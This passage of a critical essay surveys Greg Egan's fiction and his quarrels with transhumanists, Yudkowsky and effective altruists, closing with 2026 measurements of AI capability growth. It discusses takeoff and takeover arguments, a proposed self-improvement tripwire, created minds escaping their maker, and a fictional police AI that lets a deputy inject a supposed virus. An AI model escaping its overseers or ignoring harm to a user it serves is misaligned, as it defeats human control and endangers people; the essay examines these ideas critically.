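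Primo then asks why Cliff doesn't stop time in Sapphire until the bigger computer is ready. Cliff has no good answer, since the Phites would notice nothing and he has already frozen their world for long periods when it suited him. He says he is mortal, that a war is coming among his own people, and that he needs the Phites to build the machine for him. Primo observes that Cliff could have left the task to his grandchildren. Cliff returns to his first argument: "I gave you life. How can you refuse me?"

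Even if existence is a benefit, it is a strange basis for this demand. Cliff made the Phites to fight for him, but having a child in order to gain a soldier does not oblige the child to fight. Children may owe their parents something, but usually in return for years of care, and Primo has just learnt how Cliff treated the Phites.

On Sapphire's moon, Cliff leaves a black monolith that lets the Phites run experiments on real matter. Within a day they catch up with human particle physics. They then create a pocket universe and escape into it, taking the crystals with them and leaving Cliff with burns to sixty per cent of his body. His physicists disagree about whether the Phites can survive there.

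In hospital, Cliff complains that Primo has betrayed him. Lucien resigns and asks whether Cliff still believes in his war. Lucien never believed in it and worked on the project for the money. Cliff had also licensed the method for making crystals when he ran short of cash, selling his supposed enemies the means to compete with him. Egan dismisses the race argument by making the race a fantasy, which leaves open what Cliff could have justified if it had been real. Even in a real race, Cliff would have needed allies who would stay with him, and his methods gave the Phites good reason to leave.

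### Reviewers on Cliff and the Phites

Vector's *BSFA nominee* gathers several reviews of "Crystal Nights", which was nominated for a British Science Fiction Association award, followed by a long argument among readers. Karen Burnham read the story as an attack on the idea of a designer God, with Cliff showing what sort of being would choose to create through so much misery. In the story, Dehghani makes the same point when she says that a just creator would have followed Genesis literally. Some believers can avoid this criticism because, as one reader noted, a person may believe in a creator who did not steer every step of evolution.

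Several readers found Cliff cartoonish. One argued that the ending makes him look like an isolated case of insanity, suggesting that saner people needn't worry about making the same mistakes. The complaint is fair about the last page, where Cliff, drugged and happy, dreams of his own universe and the workers he'll need in it. It is less fair about the middle of the story, where most of his excuses are ordinary ones about cost and necessity.

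The most serious objection came from a reader named Abigail, who thought Egan had assumed that Phites can suffer. She argued that animals evolved pain because a slug can't keep a numerical score of how well it is doing, whereas a program can compare two numbers directly and so doesn't need pain. Another reader, Ted, answered that a line of code comparing two numbers doesn't give a creature knowledge of numbers. In a Phite, such a line might determine only whether one simulated neuron passes on a signal. Hunger would arise from millions of these lines, and a Phite able to reason about scores would need far more, so pleasure and pain would probably come first.

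Ted's reply explains why evolved creatures would have states that function like pain. Whether those states feel like anything depends on substrate independence, which Egan takes for granted. Readers who reject it can dismiss the problem, but those who are unsure still have a reason not to run Cliff's experiment.

Aaron (2009), in *Aaron's Story Recommendation of the Week*, read the title "Crystal Nights" as a reference to Kristallnacht, the Nazi attack on Jews in November 1938, and as a sign that Egan does not consider these ethical questions trivial. In a 2009 interview quoted in io9's *Greg Egan Talks Upcoming Books And The Potential Downsides Of Artificial Intelligence*, Egan said he hoped people would proceed slowly, and called it "incredibly daunting" to create a new intelligence that is happy with its place in the world.

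### A father in part

One of Cliff's competitors sells a service called AfterLife, in which dying clients talk to software that then builds avatars to converse with their relatives. Cliff thinks it is cheesy. Zendegi, published two years later, is about a man with good reasons to want something like it.

*Zendegi* (2010) follows Martin Seymour, an Australian journalist who goes to Iran in 2012 to cover an election and stays. By 2027 a popular uprising has ended clerical rule, and Martin lives in Tehran with his wife, Mahnoosh, and their young son, Javeed. Mahnoosh dies in a car accident, and Martin later learns that he has cancer. Javeed is already terrified of losing his parents. Martin also wants his son to grow up with his values, which even his closest friends in Iran don't entirely share, as T. S. Miller notes in *Strange Horizons*.

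He turns to Mahnoosh's cousin Nasim Golestani, who runs the virtual world Zendegi (Persian for "life"). As a young researcher in America, Nasim combined thousands of scans of zebra finch brains into a simulation that sang like an adult bird. The simulation's electrical activity didn't match that of any particular finch on record, but its statistics fell within the normal range.

Side-loading applies a similar method to people. Nasim starts from a public map of the human brain, which researchers compiled from thousands of dead donors, rather than scanning one person's whole brain as in *Permutation City*. She then records a living person's brain activity in an MRI scanner and uses the recordings to train the model to resemble that person. The result depends on what the person does in the scanner. Her first success is a virtual copy of Iran's football captain, Ashkan Azimi, who replays matches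 in his head while she records him. The copy has his football skills but none of his personality.

A football player needs a limited set of abilities, whereas a father has to respond sensibly to whatever his child does next. Nasim scans Martin while she shows him images and prompts his memories. To test the resulting proxy, Martin enters Zendegi using his son Javeed's avatar, so that the proxy believes it is talking to the boy, and confesses to some bad behaviour. Logos con carne's *Egan* (2022) calls the outcome a "huge fail", in which the proxy overreacts and Martin is appalled. Presumably the scans captured his anger better than whatever normally keeps it in check, which would make the proxy worse for Javeed than no virtual father at all.

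The test shows that the proxy is unfit to raise Javeed, but not whether it has experiences of its own. Nasim is confident that the virtual Azimi is not conscious, but she has no such confidence about the virtual Martin. Activists have been attacking her for "creating and enslaving conscious entities", in the words of the Publishers Weekly review of *Zendegi*. After Martin's death she decides that the activists were right. She thinks uploading a complete person would be a noble aim, but that it is wrong "to squeeze some abridged, mutilated person through the first available aperture". The novel's last line is "If you want to make it human, make it whole."

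Hibbert (2011) felt that Egan had dodged the issue in *Zendegi*, because the proxy's failure means nobody has to decide what rights a successful one would have, and nothing stops another company from carrying on. Hibbert is right about the other company but overlooks the problem that a failed proxy creates. Miller notes that before Nasim begins, her wealthy backer asks whether she is prepared to put her "botched creation out of its misery" if it doesn't work. If the virtual Martin has experiences, deleting it may be killing and running it may be cruel, and its poor performance as a father doesn't settle either question.

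Reviewers also disagreed about whether Egan had turned against his earlier books. Sauve, in *Zendegi, Greg Egan*, called the novel a "pessimistic contradiction" of them. Logos con carne wondered about this, but decided that Egan still thought uploading was possible and was writing about how difficult it would be. Nasim's approval of complete uploads supports the second reading, as does a 2009 interview in which Egan said it would be absurd to imagine people flourishing for ten thousand years without achieving uploading or something equally good.

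### Two ways of wronging a new mind

Cliff and Nasim make different mistakes. The worst of the harm in Sapphire falls on creatures who die before the escape. The Phites who do escape are complete, capable beings who might go on to live well, and Cliff could at least try to compensate them. Nasim's method doesn't require many victims, but if her proxy is conscious, it lives with the damage for as long as anyone runs it. She can't repair it, because Martin is dead and her recordings hold only part of him.

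Cliff and Martin also differ in their motives, since Cliff wants soldiers for an imaginary war, while Martin is trying to look after his son and has a real deadline. Letson (2010), in *Russell Letson reviews Greg Egan*, says that Martin's desperate search fills in the gap between "can-we and should-we". Martin is much easier to forgive than Cliff, but he too wants to create a mind for a job he has chosen for it. He can consent to the scans for himself but not for the proxy, which may have to live with the results.

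The principle "make it whole" needs some care. People with severe amnesia or brain injuries lack things most people have, and nobody thinks it was wrong for them to exist or that they matter less. Nasim's objection has to be that she, as the maker, would be deliberately producing a damaged person because the technology can't produce a whole one.

The rule is also hard to follow. Researchers are unlikely to make perfect uploads without first learning from partial models. The models of the finch's song and the footballer's reflexes seem harmless, but a model with a father's memories and temper may not be. Somewhere between them, a model might begin to have experiences, and Nasim has no way to test where.

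## Transhumanist and rationalist readers, and Egan's satire of them

The critic Russell Blackford told Egan in a 2009 interview that his themes and characters had made him "something of an icon" for transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to extend human life and abilities far beyond present limits. Some of Egan's keenest readers belonged to the rationalist community, which gathered around the sites Overcoming Bias and LessWrong from 2006 on. Its most prominent writer, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had co-founded the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) in 2000 as a nonprofit to work on safe superintelligent AI.

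### What Yudkowsky took from the novels

A 2010 LessWrong post, *Greg Egan disses stand-ins for Overcoming Bias, SIAI in new book*, quotes Yudkowsky calling *Permutation City* "simply the best science-fiction book ever written". It also quotes him saying that *Diaspora* "affected my entire train of thought about the Singularity", meaning the arrival of minds smarter than ours and what follows. The post doesn't identify the passage he had in mind. Another LessWrong reader remembered it as an example of something that shouldn't happen.

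That would fit Yudkowsky's (2001) discussion of the novel in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. He admires its originality but complains that Egan never explains why everyone became peaceful once they were free, immortal and rich. One aggressor is enough to start a war. If the best weapons can beat the best shields, a single hostile polis could destroy the others. He thinks the result is worse if shields win, because the rulers of a "hell polis" could create and torture trillions of conscious victims and nobody outside could reach them.

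His solution is the "Sysop Scenario", in which one benevolent AI acts as an operating system for the whole solar system. People could live much as they liked, but the AI would block any attempt to create a conscious being in order to abuse it, even on a home computer. Konishi polis protects its own citizens by forbidding anyone to interfere with their minds, but that rule doesn't protect people in a polis without it. "Crystal Nights", which Egan published seven years later, comes close to illustrating Yudkowsky's worry. Cliff owns the hardware the Phites live on, and nobody can stop him from starving them.

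The Sysop would have the kind of power over everyone that Konishi allows no one to have. Yudkowsky answered that power corrupts humans because evolution rewarded our ancestors for abusing it, and that an AI with a different origin needn't have the same weakness. He also wanted the AI to decide for itself whether to become a Sysop, and said he would lose his reason for favouring the idea if someone showed that hell polises wouldn't arise or that a Sysop wouldn't prevent them.

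So he took *Diaspora* mainly as a warning, though he also borrowed the pronouns ve, ver and vis from Egan's novel *Distress*, and "Introdus", *Diaspora*'s word for the mass move into the polises. He thought the book had one truly tragic figure, and took more than a year to work out that it was Inoshiro. In his reading list he recommends the book chiefly for "dissipating future shock", adding that no transhumans appear in it.

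One reader suggested on LessWrong that Egan's novels helped inspire the founders of the Singularity Institute. Another, who had read the books in about 2005, couldn't see how, because he had noticed no artificial intelligence in them. In fact, Yatima in *Diaspora* is a digital mind with no human original, but Yudkowsky agreed that the novel contains no superintelligence. A third reader thought that the Institute got its ideas about AI from the novelist Vernor Vinge, while Egan showed that people could live in the kind of future the Institute wanted. This seems the most plausible guess, because Yudkowsky sends newcomers to Vinge for the idea of the Singularity and uses Egan's polises to think about what might come afterwards.

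### Egan's objections in 2009

Egan told Blackford that he was happy for transhumanists to enjoy his books and didn't feel they had misrepresented him, but he complained that many of them had lost track of the difference between science and "SF-grade ideas". A novelist needs only an idea that doesn't obviously violate the laws of physics or logic. According to Egan, many transhumanists assume that anything desirable that passes this test is possible, practical and perhaps imminent. He had been cautious about his own inventions, guessing in 1998 that scanning a person might take fifty years longer than building a computer able to run one.

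A transhumanist once emailed Egan that it was criminal for any intelligent person not to be working on uploading, since it would solve every significant human problem. Egan found this "stupendously naive". He said that if cheap uploading arrived within ten years, the social and political upheaval could make a century of ordinary bloodshed seem mild. He didn't describe the upheaval, but *Permutation City* suggests one way it could start, with rich Copies keeping their fortunes and competing with flood victims for computers.

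This is an objection to haste, and Yudkowsky had imagined uploading at its hastiest. In his scenario, a benevolent AI sweeps the Earth with microscopic machines and offers everyone the choice to upload, along with a six-billionth share of the solar system. He expected no fight over wealth or computers because the AI would divide them fairly and prevent violence. Anyone who doubts that such an AI is coming, or that it would be benevolent, has no reason to share his confidence about sudden change.

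Egan doubted that superintelligence was coming. The idea depends on a seed AI, a hypothetical AI that could redesign itself repeatedly, with each version better at making the next. He was amazed that people wanted to hand the planet to a benign superintelligence as soon as possible, mainly to avoid enslavement by a malign one. This summary makes the argument sound absurd, but it omits Yudkowsky's premise that computing power would keep getting cheaper until a rogue state or a lone hacker could build a dangerous AI, and that no ban could prevent this. If he was right, there was a good case for building a safe one first. In Egan's story "Crystal Nights", Cliff makes much the same argument to Dehghani.

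Egan accepted that a seed AI breaks no law of physics or logic. He objected to people who thought it overwhelmingly likely, and said they were "waving their hands at close to the speed of light". Yudkowsky had in some places been more careful than the people Egan described. He proposed a safeguard for a primitive self-improving program that makes about 1,000 improvements on a normal day. If 50,000 accumulate without a programmer's review, the program stops improving itself and signals for help. At 51,000 it saves its state and shuts down. He acknowledged that this safeguard would miss a takeoff caused by a few very good improvements, and that any burst of progress might fade almost immediately.

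Suppose a program improves itself in rounds, and each round produces *r* times the gain of the round before. If *r* is one half, all the later rounds together never add more than the first did. If *r* is greater than one, the gains keep growing until something else stops them. The program improves itself in both cases, so its ability to do so isn't enough to predict an explosion. Egan gave no reason to think *r* would be small, but the people he was criticising needed evidence that it would be large.

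### The threshold of understanding

These doubts rest on a more general claim about minds. Egan told Blackford that humans have already crossed a threshold that puts us "on an equal footing" with any other being capable of abstract reasoning. He compared this to Turing completeness, the property of a computer that can carry out any calculation any other computer can, given enough time and memory. If he had the patience to keep swapping floppy disks, his 1988 Amiga 500 could run anything his 2008 iMac could, except tasks that required responding to outside events in real time. He suspected that something similar was true of understanding. Aliens with a billion years of history could tell us a great deal we didn't know, but we could understand it with enough patience and a very large notebook.

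The analogy doesn't quite establish this. A person with a notebook could in principle carry out every step of an alien's thinking by hand, just as the Amiga could run the iMac's program. But someone can follow instructions without understanding what they are for, so being able to compute a thought isn't the same as being able to grasp it. Egan also has to assume that we can break any idea into steps that a human can understand and put back together. Our success with mathematics gives this some support, but we have no example of a mind above ours to test it on.

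Yudkowsky assumed the opposite, that even a slight step above human intelligence would be as large a change as the one from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*. He asked when anyone had last taken a job from one human and given it to ten chimpanzees. If the next step is that large, a notebook won't make up the difference.

LessWrong readers pointed out that Egan could be right that people can eventually understand any AI's ideas and still be wrong about the danger from AI. AIs might think millions of times faster than people, copy themselves as soon as they had learnt a skill, and cooperate better than any human organisation. None of these advantages requires an idea that people couldn't eventually follow. In *Diaspora*, for example, the citizens think so much faster than fleshers that they fit more than two years of thought into one flesher day. In a war, the fleshers could lose to a strategy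 they would have understood given time, so Egan's exception for responding in real time is a large one.

### Caplan and the Bootstrap Project

In "Crystal Nights", Dehghani jokes that the modern version of Pascal's Wager is sucking up to transhumanists in case one of them turns into God. The satire in *Zendegi* has more specific targets. Nate Caplan tells Nasim that he has an IQ of 160 and is in perfect health, and offers her half a million dollars to make him the first person she uploads. She can reach him through his blog, "Overpowering Falsehood dot com, the number one site for rational thinking about the future".

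*Greg Egan disses stand-ins for Overcoming Bias, SIAI in new book* points out that the blog is clearly Overcoming Bias, which the economist Robin Hanson set up with Yudkowsky. Caplan is harder to identify. He shares a surname with Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's at George Mason University, but one reader took the character for a mixture of Hanson and other economists there.

The Benign Superintelligence Bootstrap Project is a stand-in for the Singularity Institute. It plans to build an AI that designs its own successor, which designs a better one, until a being with "truly God-like powers" emerges within weeks or even hours. The Project persuades a billionaire who hopes this being will make him immortal to leave it his fortune. He dies disappointed, and the Project spends five billion dollars on "padded salaries and empty verbiage".

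Caplan's rivalry with the Project also fits the real people. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Hanson and Yudkowsky argued at length over whether one AI could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it could, while Hanson expected more gradual change spread over many competitors.

The LessWrong post quotes a reviewer who found the satire feeble because Egan was too nice to be nasty and not accurate enough to be a good mimic. Some of it is accurate, though. The phrase about hours is hardly an exaggeration, since Yudkowsky had written in 2001 that a self-improving machine could conceivably go "a very, very long way in an hour". The portrayal of the billionaire is less fair to Yudkowsky. His AI would share the solar system equally, regardless of how many "green pieces of paper" anyone owned, so a donor could not buy immortality from it. The Singularity Institute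 also never had five billion dollars to spend.

One reader who had finished the novel thought the portrait of Caplan was funny and nothing to take personally. Another was more hurt and made a better objection, that Egan seemed to imagine rationalists as selfish, alike and highly competent, when many of them were struggling to write a few useful pages a day. They also shared the worry behind *Zendegi*, that people might make minds from partial copies of human brains and do something terrible. A satirist can still mock people who share his concern if he thinks they are deluded about their power to prevent the danger.

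### Very small probabilities

In 2011 Egan commented on the blog of the mathematical physicist John Baez, who had been interviewing Yudkowsky. He accused Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom of inventing probabilities for extremely unlikely events and adjusting them until their own projects looked more valuable than anything else a person could do. He added that some people found this hard to resist because the idea of "saving the universe" appealed to their vanity.

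Baez agreed that multiplying a huge benefit by a tiny probability is an unstable way to make decisions. If a project that could save 10<sup>16</sup> future lives has one chance in ten billion of succeeding, its expected value is a million lives. If it has one chance in ten trillion, its expected value is a thousand. Nobody has good grounds for choosing between those probabilities, so the answer depends on a number that people have more or less made up.

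A LessWrong reader replied that a small chance every year can add up. With an independent 1 per cent chance each year, the chance of a disaster within a century is 63 per cent (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>). This is correct, but the argument only works if the yearly chance is already considerable. At one in a billion a year, the risk over a century is about one in ten million.

The disagreement is about whether dangerous superintelligence is unlikely enough for Baez's problem to arise. Egan said that Yudkowsky's case rested on appeals to intuition, and admitted that the case against him did too. That is a good reason to refuse to give up everything else for Yudkowsky's cause, but not to call the danger immensely unlikely, because Egan was relying on intuition for that as well.

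### "Death and the Gorgon"

Egan returned to these readers in "Death and the Gorgon", published in *Asimov's* in early 2024. Beth, a sheriff in Colorado, investigates the collapse of a mine that held the frozen heads of a hundred people who had hoped to be revived. Many of them had won their places in a lottery for the terminally ill run by Optimized Giving, a charity concerned with the future of humanity. Beth comes to suspect that the charity gives these places to dying people who agree to carry out murders for organised criminals.

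In *Comment on “Death and the Gorgon”*, the rationalist writer Zack M. Davis recognises the story's charity as a spoof of effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good, and in particular of its longtermists, who give priority to the far future. He says he has no loyalty to the movement's leaders, and he accepts several of Egan's criticisms. He agrees that longtermists treat climate change as a lesser threat to human survival, and that Bostrom argued that delays in colonising space prevent enormous numbers of possible lives. He also accepts that effective altruists, though they never took money for arranging murders, did take it from Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded his fraudulent cryptocurrency business to raise money for their causes.

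Davis's main criticism is that Egan mostly dismisses ideas without arguing against them. The narrator describes superintelligent AI and simulated universes as clichés from old science fiction, but they could still be true. Davis does find one proper argument, in which Beth compares people who think they control the happiness of the next trillion years to a child who imagines twirling a rope millions of miles long. The comparison raises a real difficulty, because the future may be vast without anyone alive today having much influence over it.

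He is also puzzled by the last line, in which Beth mocks the "fools" who believe that computers will be omnipotent. In Egan's own fiction, software people undertake engineering on an astronomical scale, and the Phites outwit their maker. Davis adds that several eminent academics signed a 2023 statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. One was Daniel Dennett, and Egan's account of the mind often resembles his. Their signatures make it hard to treat belief in the danger as peculiar to one cult, though they don't prove that the danger is real.

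The story's point about chatbots is more original. Beth's deputy, Ken, treats the police department's AI, Sherlock, as a friend. During an undercover operation he impersonates a follower of the charity, with Sherlock telling him what the man would say. When his contact orders him to inject himself with a supposedly deadly virus, Sherlock predicts that the man would do it, and Ken does. The prediction may well be correct, but a friend would have thought about what was going to happen to Ken. One reader objected that an AI could make the same prediction and still warn Ken if he asked whether he should obey, and Ken's mistake was to rely on the prediction without asking.

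In the discussion that followed, another reader described reading the opening chapter of *Diaspora* to ChatGPT to help it understand itself, as the orphan does in the story. Davis replied that Egan was mocking exactly this kind of enthusiasm. Davis thinks that chatbots are like uploads in some ways and might conceivably matter morally, but that we shouldn't settle the question by taking their words literally. A third reader agreed that chatbots probably aren't people, but worried that we have no test for when that changes, a problem Nasim also faces with the virtual Martin.

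Someone on Twitter found it funny that LessWrong readers like Egan's books. Egan replied that some of them still like the "early, funny ones", from before there was a cult for him to mock. Davis says he enjoys the later work too, and credits both Egan and LessWrong with teaching him to think clearly.

### Egan's doubts in 2026

Egan has never doubted that software could be conscious, but he has underestimated some of the companies working on AI. For years he complained on his website that Google illustrated his biography with a photograph of an engineering professor who shares his name. He called it laughable that Google would ever use AI to make sense of information on the web, which its models now do routinely.

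Egan's doubts about seed AI need a separate test. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported the length of tasks that AI models complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which are largely about software. Models also usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks.

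This makes the first step of the seed AI argument much more credible than it seemed in 2009, because coding and optimisation are a large part of the work of building a better AI. Egan's remark about hand-waving is no longer an adequate reply to someone who can point to measurements. But a doubling every 3.6 months is growth of only 4 or 5 per cent a week, while the Bootstrap Project expected its machine to go from its first redesign to God-like powers in weeks or hours. The recent gains also came with new chips, enormous spending and the work of human researchers, so we can't tell from them how fast an AI would improve on its own.

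Yudkowsky's supporters could reply that the doubling time will shrink as AI takes over more of the research. If it fell to days without a matching increase in hardware, that would be strong evidence for the kind of takeoff Egan ridiculed.
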